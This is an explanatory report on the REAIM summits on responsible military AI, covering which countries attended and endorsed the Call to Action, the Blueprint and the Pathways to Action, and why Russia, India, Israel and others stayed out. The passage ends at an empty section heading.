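# Which countries joined the REAIM summits on military AI, and which endorsed their documents

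## The Hague, 2023: the first endorsements and the decision not to invite Russia

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits about how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea began the series with a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya is due to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Ministers, diplomats, companies, academics and campaigners attend, and each summit so far has ended with a document that governments may endorse.

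The Call to Action, from The Hague, is a broad statement that militaries should use AI responsibly and that states should keep discussing how. The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul, is more specific and includes a line on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The Pathways to Action came from the A Coruña summit, where Spain wanted to turn agreed principles into practical measures, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*.

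None of the three documents is a treaty. A state that endorses one publicly declares its support but ratifies nothing, and no court or inspector can enforce the text. The host country's foreign ministry keeps the list of endorsers, and states can join after the summit, so any count needs a date. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), for instance, introduces its list of supporters with "As of today".

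### Who received an invitation, and who came

The Hague summit goes back to a motion that the Dutch MP Koopmans and others put to parliament in April 2019. The foreign and defence ministers, Wopke Hoekstra and Kajsa Ollongren, reported on the preparations in letters to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. In July 2022, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), they wrote that they wanted as broad a group of countries as possible to agree on a common agenda, and that they had begun closer talks with 17 countries about the possible political outcome. Hoekstra launched the summit that September, with the UN's disarmament chief and representatives of 15 other countries present, according to the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary papers. In January 2023, a further letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) reported that South Korea had agreed to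 co-host and that the government was aiming for a closing declaration.

The summit had a public part and a closed one. The Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) announced that experts and other interested people from anywhere in the world could sign up for the public part from 1 December 2022. Governments came by invitation, and the Dutch do not seem to have published a full list of those they invited. In the Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Dutch delegation told its partners that letters had gone to the EU's foreign policy chief and every EU foreign minister. Six days before the summit opened, the news agency AFP's *Killer AI* (2023) reported that Dutch officials said they had invited China as a key player in technology and AI, but had left out Russia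 because of its invasion of Ukraine.

AFP had expected around 50 countries, but 80 government delegations came. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote to parliament in June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), which also gives the number of delegations. The figure of 100 includes the nationalities of company staff, academics and campaigners, so 80 is the better count of states. The governments met behind closed doors on the second day, many of them at ministerial level, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Russia was not invited because of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend either, Toby Sterling reported for Reuters in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023).

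### What the Call to Action asked for

The text that REAIM issued commits its endorsers to very little. Most of its 25 numbered paragraphs begin with "we recognise", "we invite", "we encourage" or a similar phrase. Paragraph 6 comes nearest to a promise, saying that the endorsers will try to keep people "responsible and accountable" for military decisions made with the help of AI. It doesn't specify which decisions or how anyone would check. Paragraph 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on military AI, but sets no deadline or minimum content. Paragraph 8 warns that adopting AI too slowly may put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm, so governments in a hurry and governments with doubts can both find support in it.

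The word "weapon" does not appear in the text because of a decision the Dutch had made early on. States already discuss autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one) in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. In their July 2022 letter, the ministers had ruled out using the summit to make decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

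In Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), a set of written questions and answers, the Dutch MP Hammelburg asked why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers answered in April that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to push the subject up the agenda and contribute to stronger regulation in the longer run. They wrote that a broad group of countries had now committed itself to a process that should lead to responsible use, and that there was only limited support for negotiating a ban outside the CCW. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Sterling that states could now develop military AI however they saw fit as long as they could call it "responsible", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was.

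Both sides are probably describing the same trade-off. The text was general enough for the United States and China to endorse easily, and the Dutch wanted both. But it offered much less to governments pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons. A few weeks later, Just Security reported that it was unresolved whether these governments saw the initiative as a help or a risk to their goals, and noted that Brazil, South Africa and Austria had not endorsed it.

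### How many states endorsed it

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers, and Just Security gave the same number in March 2023. One of the 57, Palestine, is a UN observer and not a member, so the list covers 56 of the UN's 193 member states. It includes 24 of the 27 EU members. The other three are Austria, Hungary and Ireland, whose foreign ministers had received the Dutch letter. Four endorsers are in Africa (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three are in Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador).

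Most of the other published figures are roundings of 57. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) reported 60 countries. Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote "almost 60" in a letter in April and "more than 50" in another in June. The number of endorsements almost certainly didn't fall between the two letters, because both phrases fit 57, officials had already used "more than 50" in an internal memo of 21 April, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), and there is no sign that any state withdrew.

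The figure of "more than 60" in Sterling's report for Reuters is harder to explain. It can't be 57 rounded, and late endorsements would have made the official list longer than a count from the day of the summit, not shorter. The caption of the photograph that ran with the report describes representatives of more than 60 countries posing after the summit. Perhaps the number of governments pictured was mistaken for the number that had signed.

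The summit in The Hague drew 80 government delegations, and 57 governments endorsed the document, so at least 23 attended without endorsing. The number is higher if any endorsers did not attend. India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel were among those that attended but did not endorse. In their June letter, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that these countries had not yet been able to join "on the basis of various considerations", which they did not list, and that the Netherlands would keep them involved.

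### Russia's absence in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Russia did not endorse the Call to Action, although some online reference articles list it alongside China as an endorser. Russia is not on the Dutch list, and Just Security identified it as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not support the text. The articles' error may have started as a slip for "the United States and China", the two countries that news reports led with.

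The hosts said they did not invite Russia because of its conduct. Judged only by its importance in the field, Russia would have had as good a claim to a seat as many of the 80 governments that came. The organisers had the war in mind from early on, and the ministers' letter of July 2022 opens its case for the summit with the Russian invasion and its effect on European security.

South Korea did not invite Russia in 2024 either, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) and AFP, which again gave the invasion as the reason. The Japan Times (2024), however, named Russia, with China and Israel, among participating countries that had refused to back the Blueprint. This is very likely a mistake, because The Japan Times mentioned Russia only in passing, while the other two reports dealt with the invitation directly. Konstantin Vorontsov,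 deputy head of the Russian delegation, confirmed Russia's absence in October 2025, when he complained to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that discussions at such summits took place without the Russian Federation (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025).

There is less evidence about whether Russia was invited to the A Coruña summit. Russia is not among the 45 endorsers on the Spanish ministry's running list, but neither Spain nor Russia appears to have said publicly whether Russia was invited. Four months later, Russian officials were still describing REAIM as a format with limited membership, which suggests, but does not prove, that the decision not to invite Russia still stood.

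### Russia's case against the summits

Russia has set out its objections in three UN papers, each more pointed than the last. A 2025 Russian submission to the UN Secretary-General called the meetings "non-inclusive summits" organised by a group of Western states, and argued that documents which ignore some parties' views cannot serve as a basis for further work. In a speech in October, Vorontsov said that a few states work out standards "within a narrow circle" and then present everyone else with arrangements made behind closed doors. He also complained about reports from expert bodies set up in the same way. He did not name them, but he probably meant the Global Commission on military AI that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague. In June 2026 a Russian working paper criticised REAIM by name, called it destructive, and predicted that its standards would be "imposed on the international community"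 as ready-made solutions.

In the same working paper, Russia objects to the idea of "responsible" use, asking who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. It argues that international law has no such category, and that the countries now ahead in the technology would define it to suit themselves, preserving their own freedom of action while holding back development in "undesirable" countries. A government with this view would have had trouble endorsing a document with "responsible" in its title, even if it had been invited.

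After the first two summits, Vorontsov said that they take place without "the overwhelming majority" of UN members. Eighty delegations came to The Hague, equal to about 41 percent of the UN's membership, and The Japan Times counted 96 countries in Seoul, almost exactly half. His description exaggerates the absences at the first summit and is plainly false for the second. The claim is more accurate if it refers to endorsement, since roughly seven in ten UN members are not on the Call to Action's list.

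The claim that major developers of military AI are absent is true of Russia but hard to sustain for any other country. The United States and China attended both summits, and India and Israel attended the one in The Hague. The organisers were not all Western either. South Korea has been a host from the start, and Singapore and Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Still, Just Security, which does not side with Moscow on this, judged from the people who ran the sessions in The Hague and the prominent names on the programme that Western states and their partners were largely driving the issue.

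The "narrow circle" is the best-supported part of the charge. The Dutch did begin with a group of 17 countries. Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament in June 2023 that the Call to Action had grown out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and that it also drew on talks with companies, academics and civil society. That circle is wider than the Russian papers suggest, but much smaller than the 80 governments that came to The Hague. South Korea briefed diplomats from around 90 countries before the second summit, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), but the briefing took place about 40 days ahead and was meant to report on preparations, not to involve those countries in writing the outcome. Paragraph 25 of the Call to Action is an open invitation to join, but the text was already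 finished.

The first summit's document is hard to describe as imposed. At least 23 governments attended and declined to endorse it, and they faced no penalty because the document contains none.

The organisers had answered the charge of bypassing the UN before Russia made it. Under the ministers' letter of July 2022, the summit's results were to feed into existing UN and regional bodies. In June 2023 the organisers wrote that REAIM was broader than the mandate of the CCW's expert group, because it also covered areas such as data analysis and decision support, and that it was not an alternative platform for formal negotiations or decisions on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly has since started its own talks on military AI, and GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) described the A Coruña summit as running alongside that "more formal and inclusive"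 process.

In all three papers, Russia's diplomats insist that the expert group already deals with military AI well beyond autonomous weapons, so REAIM duplicates its work. They want the discussion to stay there and in the UN Disarmament Commission. Both bodies are more inclusive than REAIM, and both work by consensus, so any single state, including Russia, can block a decision. Russia says it sees no convincing reason for any new restrictions on weapons that use AI.

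Leaving Russia out fits awkwardly with the Dutch government's view of treaties. In their April 2023 answers, Hoekstra and Ollongren defended the CCW because all the great military powers belong to it, and doubted that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be effective without them. The foreign ministry's internal memo of the same month similarly argues that binding agreements on military AI in general only make sense if enough countries support them. A summit series without Russia can build support for such agreements among other states, but by the ministers' reasoning it is a poor place to conclude them.

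## Seoul, 2024: more states attend, and India and Israel hold back

The second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report, states that 1,952 people from 96 countries attended, including 38 officials of ministerial rank. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint for Action.

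Sixteen more countries attended the Seoul summit than the one in The Hague, but only four more endorsed the resulting document. The share of attending countries that endorsed fell from about 71 percent to about 64 percent.

### Thirty or thirty-five non-endorsers

Ninety-six governments attended and 61 endorsed the document, which leaves 35 that attended without endorsing it. However, Joyce Lee of Reuters put that number at "roughly 30" in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also gave 30.

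The two figures may start from different counts of attendance. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the ministerial roundtable on the second day brought together representatives of "over 90 states", and subtracting 61 from a little over 90 leaves about 30. The Korea Herald's figure of 96 is the number of countries the participants came from, so it could include countries that sent only academics or company staff, like the figure of more than 100 countries for The Hague. But Lee reported in an earlier Reuters story, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that 96 nations had sent government representatives. If so, the answer is 35 and "roughly 30" is a loose rounding. South Korea does not seem to have published a number that would settle it.

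The Blueprint had 61 endorsers, up from 57 for the Call to Action at The Hague. China dropped out, and Malaysia apparently did too. Malaysia had endorsed the Call to Action, but *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, counts only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines as Southeast Asian endorsers of the Blueprint. At least six states must therefore have endorsed for the first time, including Brunei, the Philippines, Pakistan and Ukraine. The others are harder to identify because there does not seem to be a complete public list of the 61.

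### What the Blueprint added to the Call to Action

The 20-paragraph text that REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul is more specific than the Call to Action. Paragraph 4 lists the uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 3 warns of arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 9 says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and calls for appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force. It also says personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces.

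Paragraph 11 encourages legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would break international law. RSIS counted this among the Blueprint's most useful points, but noted that few countries can carry out such reviews and that a general-purpose technology is harder to assess than a missile.

Most news reports highlighted paragraph 5. It says that AI must not help states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, then calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" makes this broader than requiring a human to launch the weapons, since it would presumably cover the warnings and assessments a leader receives beforehand. The word "sovereign" leaves the decision with each nuclear-armed state, and the paragraph provides no way to verify what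 those states do.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Lee that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". He said the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make, which overstates the text. Paragraph 10 mentions testing protocols, oversight mechanisms and accountability frameworks, but it commits states only to further discussions on developing them. In the other two paragraphs that begin with "commit", states promise to cooperate on capacity-building and to hold more dialogue. RSIS complained that the document came with no guidance on implementation and no resources.

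The Blueprint is weaker than the earlier Call to Action on data governance, meaning rules on how militaries collect, store and use data. The Call to Action said that adequate mechanisms "should be established and ensured from the early design phase onwards", while the Blueprint only acknowledges that states need to discuss them further. RSIS nevertheless praised the Blueprint for stressing data governance.

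The document also includes reassurances for governments that want to build military AI quickly. Paragraph 12 says that work on responsible use need not hamper research and development, and paragraph 18 calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called the document an incremental step and told Lee that going too fast would put many countries off.

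The Blueprint's line on nuclear weapons probably does not explain why India and Israel did not endorse it. Both have nuclear weapons (Israel neither confirms nor denies it), but so do the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, which all endorsed the Blueprint. India and Israel had also turned down the Call to Action, which does not mention nuclear weapons. China rejected the Blueprint too, but two months later it agreed with the United States that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as RSIS noted.

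### India

India attended the summits in The Hague and Seoul and endorsed neither document. It is not on the Spanish list for 2026 either. The evidence that it sent a delegation to A Coruña is weak. NEXT IAS's *Military AI and the Urgency of Guardrails*, a set of study notes for exam candidates, says that India abstained from signing there.

The Indian government does not appear to have explained any of these decisions in public. It has said a good deal about military AI elsewhere, and most of it sounds similar to REAIM's positions. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025), Sibi George, speaking for the foreign ministry, told the UN Security Council that India was committed to responsible military AI, supported collective efforts to regulate it appropriately, and had developed a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence.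 India had also supported resolution 79/239, the General Assembly's first on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had led.

The closest thing to a stated objection is about the forum. George said that states should settle arms control and disarmament inclusively and transparently "within the appropriate forums", and noted that the UN Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly were already discussing military AI. He did not mention REAIM, but its summits, with their guest lists and largely pre-written texts, poorly match the inclusive and transparent process he described.

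Russia makes a similar argument about forums, but India has not attacked REAIM as Russia has. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that in June 2026 India co-sponsored a session on military AI that the UN's disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea. India seems happy to work with the summits' founders on military AI as long as the work happens at the UN.

George also warned against the "stigmatisation of technologies" and said that nobody should restrict access to them for development. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, its reply to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, likewise begins with what AI could do to reduce poverty. Paragraph 6 of the Blueprint may have caused some unease on this point, because it calls for measures to keep military AI out of the hands of "irresponsible actors", and such measures can turn into export controls. But the paragraph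 also says that they should not undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes, and India had already declined the 2023 text, which has no such paragraph, so paragraph 6 is at most a small part of the explanation.

*AI in Warfare*, an article from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, described the government's approach in October 2024 as "wait and watch". It called India a beginner in military AI, with a task force dating from 2018 and a Defence AI Council from 2019. It argued that India should join early and help write the rules, or it would have to ask for changes to finished ones, as it had with nuclear agreements. The article makes some mistakes about the summit, such as listing China among the Blueprint's endorsers, and cites no official for the "wait and watch" description.

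Some evidence supports that reading, though. In January 2025, four months after Seoul, India's defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar in New Delhi on the country's approach to military AI, with a restricted session on the last day, according to MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025). So the ministries may still have been working out what they wanted.

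*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, also from the defence institute MP-IDSA, describes India as championing "flexible, voluntary commitments" on military AI. If this is right, India's refusals are harder to explain, because all three REAIM documents are voluntary and the first two are almost too flexible. The choice of forum is the best available explanation and the only one supported by India's own statements.

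### Israel

Israel attended the summits in The Hague and Seoul but endorsed neither document, and it is not on the 2026 list. Neither Spain nor Israel seems to have said whether an Israeli delegation went to A Coruña.

The Israeli government does not appear to have given a reason for holding back. The most direct explanation comes from the Israeli news site Ynet, which reported after the first summit that Israel feared the commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies. The report quotes no official, so this is probably the journalist's inference.

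The explanation is plausible but can't be complete, since the Call to Action is not binding and itself acknowledges the risk of falling behind. Ukraine endorsed the more specific Blueprint in 2024, while it was fighting a much larger enemy and already rolling out AI-enabled drones.

Israel may have worried more about criticism than about legal limits. Critics can cite a document's standards even if nobody enforces them, and Israel had more battlefield use of AI to defend than most of the states attending. According to CENJOWS, Israel described its 11-day war in Gaza in 2021 as its first AI war. By the Seoul summit, it was fighting a far longer one. CENJOWS recounts an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender. They said it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they spent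 around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account.

A government facing such allegations had an obvious reason to avoid the Blueprint, which singles out decision support in combat and calls for personnel to be able to trace and explain a system's outputs. This is also an inference, and it fits 2024 better than February 2023, when the war had not begun and the proposed document was much vaguer.

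Israel's 2025 reply to the UN Secretary-General's request for views under resolution 79/239 suggests a more general caution. The reply, *Israel's input following UNGA resolution 79/239*, "notes" the resolution, a neutral term in diplomacy, whereas India told the Security Council that it had supported the resolution. Israel adds that the concept of AI is "subject to a range of possible interpretations, that may be refined over time". Neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint defines AI, so a government that considers the term unsettled might hesitate to endorse principles about it. But Israel was answering the UN's request, not explaining what it did at the summits.

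### The 15 largest military spenders

India and Israel both have large armed forces, which suggests that countries with the most military power to lose may hold back more than others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) ranks countries by military spending, and the 15 biggest spenders accounted for 80 percent of the world total in 2025. The table shows which of them endorsed each document. The spending figures for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates.

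| Rank | Country | Spending in 2025 (US$ billion) | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 954 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | China | 336 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Russia | 190 | No (not invited) | No (not invited) | No |
| 4 | Germany | 114 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | India | 92.1 | No | No | No |
| 6 | United Kingdom | 89.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
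| 7 | Ukraine | 84.1 | No (did not attend) | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Saudi Arabia | 83.2 | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| 9 | France | 68.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Japan | 62.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Israel | 48.3 | No | No | No |
| 12 | Italy | 48.1 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| 13 | South Korea | 47.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 14 | Poland | 46.8 | Yes | Unconfirmed | No |
| 15 | Spain | 40.2 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes |

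The 2023 and 2026 columns come from the official Dutch and Spanish lists. For 2024, Daum names most of the endorsers in the table, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* adds Germany. Italy, Spain and Poland endorsed in 2023 and may well have done so again. Saudi Arabia did not endorse in 2023, and it does not seem to have explained its position.

As a group, the large militaries have been no less likely to endorse than other countries. Ten of the 15 endorsed in 2023 and eight in 2026, compared with about one in four of the UN's other 178 members in 2023 and one in five in 2026. Many smaller states never attended, so it is somewhat fairer to compare only the countries that were present. In The Hague, ten of the 13 large militaries present (all but Russia and Ukraine) endorsed the Call to Action, or 77 percent, compared with 71 percent of all delegations.

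The hypothesis fits the five largest spenders better, though five countries are a very small sample. Three of them endorsed in 2023, two in 2024 and only Germany in 2026. Among the next ten, seven endorsed in 2023 and seven in 2026, with Ukraine joining and Poland dropping out. At 2025 spending levels, the endorsers of the 2023 Call to Action account for 78 percent of the 15 countries' combined budgets, and the endorsers of the 2026 Pathways to Action for 24 percent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the United States and China.

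In the 2026 column, endorsement follows alliances more closely than size. Five of the eight endorsers are NATO members. Of the other three, Japan and South Korea are allies of the United States, and Ukraine depends on Western support. The main exceptions are Poland and the United States, which belong to NATO but did not endorse.

Pakistan doesn't fit that pattern either. It is 31st in the ranking, with a budget of $11.9 billion, about an eighth of India's, and it ordered aircraft and missiles from China in 2025, according to SIPRI. It endorsed the two later documents but not the Call to Action, while India endorsed none of the three. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 they fought each other with combat aircraft, drones and missiles. India's nuclear weapons and dangerous neighbour therefore can't explain its refusals by themselves.

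The rivalry may have made Pakistan's endorsements less persuasive in New Delhi. In his speech to the Security Council that September, George said every country had to commit to responsible military AI, including the Council's current members, among them Pakistan. He then accused "a country in our neighbourhood" of sponsoring cross-border terrorism for decades, and said responsible conduct applied to all aspects of state policy.

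## A Coruña, 2026: why fewer states endorsed

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. More than 1,500 people registered, according to the closing statement from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), compared with the nearly 2,000 who attended in Seoul. Thirty-five governments endorsed the Pathways to Action, the fewest of the three summits, though the ministry's statement does not mention the number.

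### The count by date

On the closing day, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That is 41 percent, although the story's first line says "around a third". Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, put the number at 40. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' running list had reached 45 by July, and there is no sign of additions since.

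| Summit and date of count | Endorsers | Countries attending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | 80 | 71% |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | 96 | 64% |
| A Coruña, 5 February 2026 | 35 | 85 | 41% |
| A Coruña, 26 February 2026 | 40 | 85 | 47% at most |
| A Coruña, July 2026 | 45 | 85 | 53% at most |

The last two percentages assume that all ten late endorsers had sent delegations. If none had, the share of attending countries that endorsed is still 41 percent. The names of the original 35 endorsers do not seem to be public, so it is hard to say which governments endorsed late.

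The fairest comparison with Seoul uses the count of 35 from the A Coruña summit itself, because The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) took Seoul's figure of 61 from a document released on that summit's last day. By this measure, endorsements fell by 26, or 43 percent. Using the July list of 45, they fell by 16, or 26 percent, but that compares a count taken five months after a summit with one taken on the day. Seoul's total may also have grown after the summit, although nobody seems to have published a higher one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written the week after A Coruña, contrasted 35 endorsers with about 60 at each earlier summit. That was accurate at the time, but anyone who repeats the 35 today understates the support.

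The number of countries attending is also a little uncertain, because Spain's closing statement gives a combined figure of "more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations". If five of the 85 were organisations, the 35 endorsers would be 44 percent of the states present, still far below the figure for Seoul.

### Who stayed, who left and who joined

Of the 57 governments on the Dutch government's 2023 list, 33 are also on the Spanish 2026 list and 24 are not. Twelve of the 2026 endorsers were not on the 2023 list.

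| Region | On both lists | 2023 only | 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia | Austria, Hungary, Ireland |
| Rest of Europe, Turkey and the Caucasus | Armenia, Georgia, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia | Albania, Iceland, Ukraine |
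| Middle East | None | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen | None |
| Africa | Morocco | Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal |
| Americas | Canada, Chile, Ecuador | El Salvador, United States | Panama |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | China, Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines |

Each endorsement applies to one document, so a government in the "2023 only" column has not withdrawn its endorsement of the Call to Action and, as far as anyone knows, still supports it. These governments may have objected to the new text, put off a decision or not come to A Coruña. Spain does not seem to have published a list of delegations that would separate these cases.

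The A Coruña list has 12 fewer states than the 2023 list, and the Middle East accounts for half of the difference. All six of the region's 2023 endorsers are missing, and no other state in the region has joined. Morocco is the only Arab League member on the A Coruña list. Hardly any commentary on the summit mentions this, perhaps because most of the attention went to the absence of the United States and China.

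Europe's losses were larger, but gains offset most of them. Twenty-four EU members endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, and 22 endorsed the Pathways in 2026. Five dropped out, while the three that had not endorsed in 2023 all joined. European states, including Turkey and the Caucasus, make up 69 percent of the 2026 list, up from 61 percent in 2023.

A full comparison with Seoul isn't possible because press reports and commentaries identify only 14 of the Blueprint's 61 endorsers. Twelve of those are on the Spanish list, and the other two are the United States and Brunei. But reporters tend to name prominent countries, which seem to have been the most likely to endorse again. At least 16 of the Blueprint's endorsers must be missing from the July list, so most of the governments that dropped out between Seoul and A Coruña can't be identified. Some of the 24 in the table had probably dropped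 out by 2024, as China had.

### A more practical text

None of the 24 governments appears to have explained publicly why it did not endorse the Pathways, apart from whatever the United States and China have said. The available explanations come from unnamed delegates, an adviser, outside analysts and a Dutch minister who spoke in general terms.

The adviser is Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Afina does not speak for a government, but she was well placed to hear objections because, according to UNIDIR (2026), the institute advised all three host countries and ran the 2025 regional consultations.

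The documents did become more concrete, as Spain had intended. The Call to Action had left the content of national frameworks to each government. In the text that REAIM issued in A Coruña, paragraphs 13 to 21 supply much of that content:

- Paragraph 14 has states consider assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before they deploy it, and updating the assessment as conditions change.
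- Paragraph 15 covers testing, and links each system to the particular uses for which it has passed its tests.
- Paragraph 16 calls for legal reviews of weapons and methods of warfare that use AI.
- Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails over a system's whole life, with a way to report incidents.
- Paragraph 21 encourages each country to name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

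Paragraph 23 suggests that states, on a voluntary basis, share their policies and their methods for legal reviews, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider crisis-communication arrangements.

These paragraphs make it easier to check whether a government is doing what it endorsed. An opposition politician or a journalist can ask a defence ministry whether it keeps audit trails, and the ministry has to answer yes or no. Most of the 2023 Call to Action gives no basis for such an awkward question. Governments that hadn't started this work, or didn't want to discuss it, therefore had a new reason not to endorse in 2026.

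Still, the Pathways demand less than the list suggests. Paragraph 7 introduces all the recommendations as an invitation, to be followed "as applicable". Paragraph 14 only says "consider", and paragraph 23 calls for sharing only where it is consistent with national security. Paragraph 16 is one of the firmest ("conduct legal reviews"), but most states already have a duty to review new weapons because they belong to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

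The Pathways are weaker than the Blueprint on the most political questions. The Blueprint asked for measures on human control over the use of force, but the words "human control" do not appear in the Pathways. Paragraph 12 of the Pathways says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. Spain's closing statement went further than anything in the Pathways, stressing human control "at all times", especially over the use of force.

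The Pathways also leave out the Blueprint's clause on nuclear weapons. Some governments may have disliked that clause in 2024, but it can't explain the fall in endorsements in 2026, because the drafters had already removed it. Removing it probably didn't drive many states away either, since Austria and Ireland, two of Europe's keenest supporters of nuclear disarmament, both endorsed the text without it.

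RSIS considered the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains well why the Pathways do not include the Global Commission on military AI's proposal for a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, but it explains less well why they dropped the Blueprint's much milder clause. Four nuclear-armed states had endorsed that clause, and three of them (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) also endorsed the Pathways.

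The commission had made five core recommendations, and by RSIS's count the Pathways include two. The document leaves out the nuclear agreement, a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts, although paragraph 24 does mention regional centres of excellence and directories of contact points. So the drafters had dropped or weakened the most ambitious ideas before asking governments to endorse the document.

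The lists give Afina's explanation mixed support. If concrete recommendations were the main obstacle, one might expect countries with small defence ministries to have left and those with large ones to have stayed. Yemen, Montenegro and El Salvador fit this pattern, as do Germany, France and Japan. Poland and Estonia don't; Estonia is small but has one of the most digitally advanced governments in Europe. Ghana and Senegal joined despite their modest armed forces, as did Panama, which has no army. A more practical text may also have attracted some states. Austria, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, didn't endorse the vague 2023 text but did endorse the detailed one. However, it may have already joined in Seoul, and a single country is weak evidence.

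Discomfort with the detail is probably part of why fewer states endorsed, since someone close to the talks reported it and the texts changed in the way she described. It is impossible to tell how much it mattered without knowing which governments complained.

### The delay and the lower attendance

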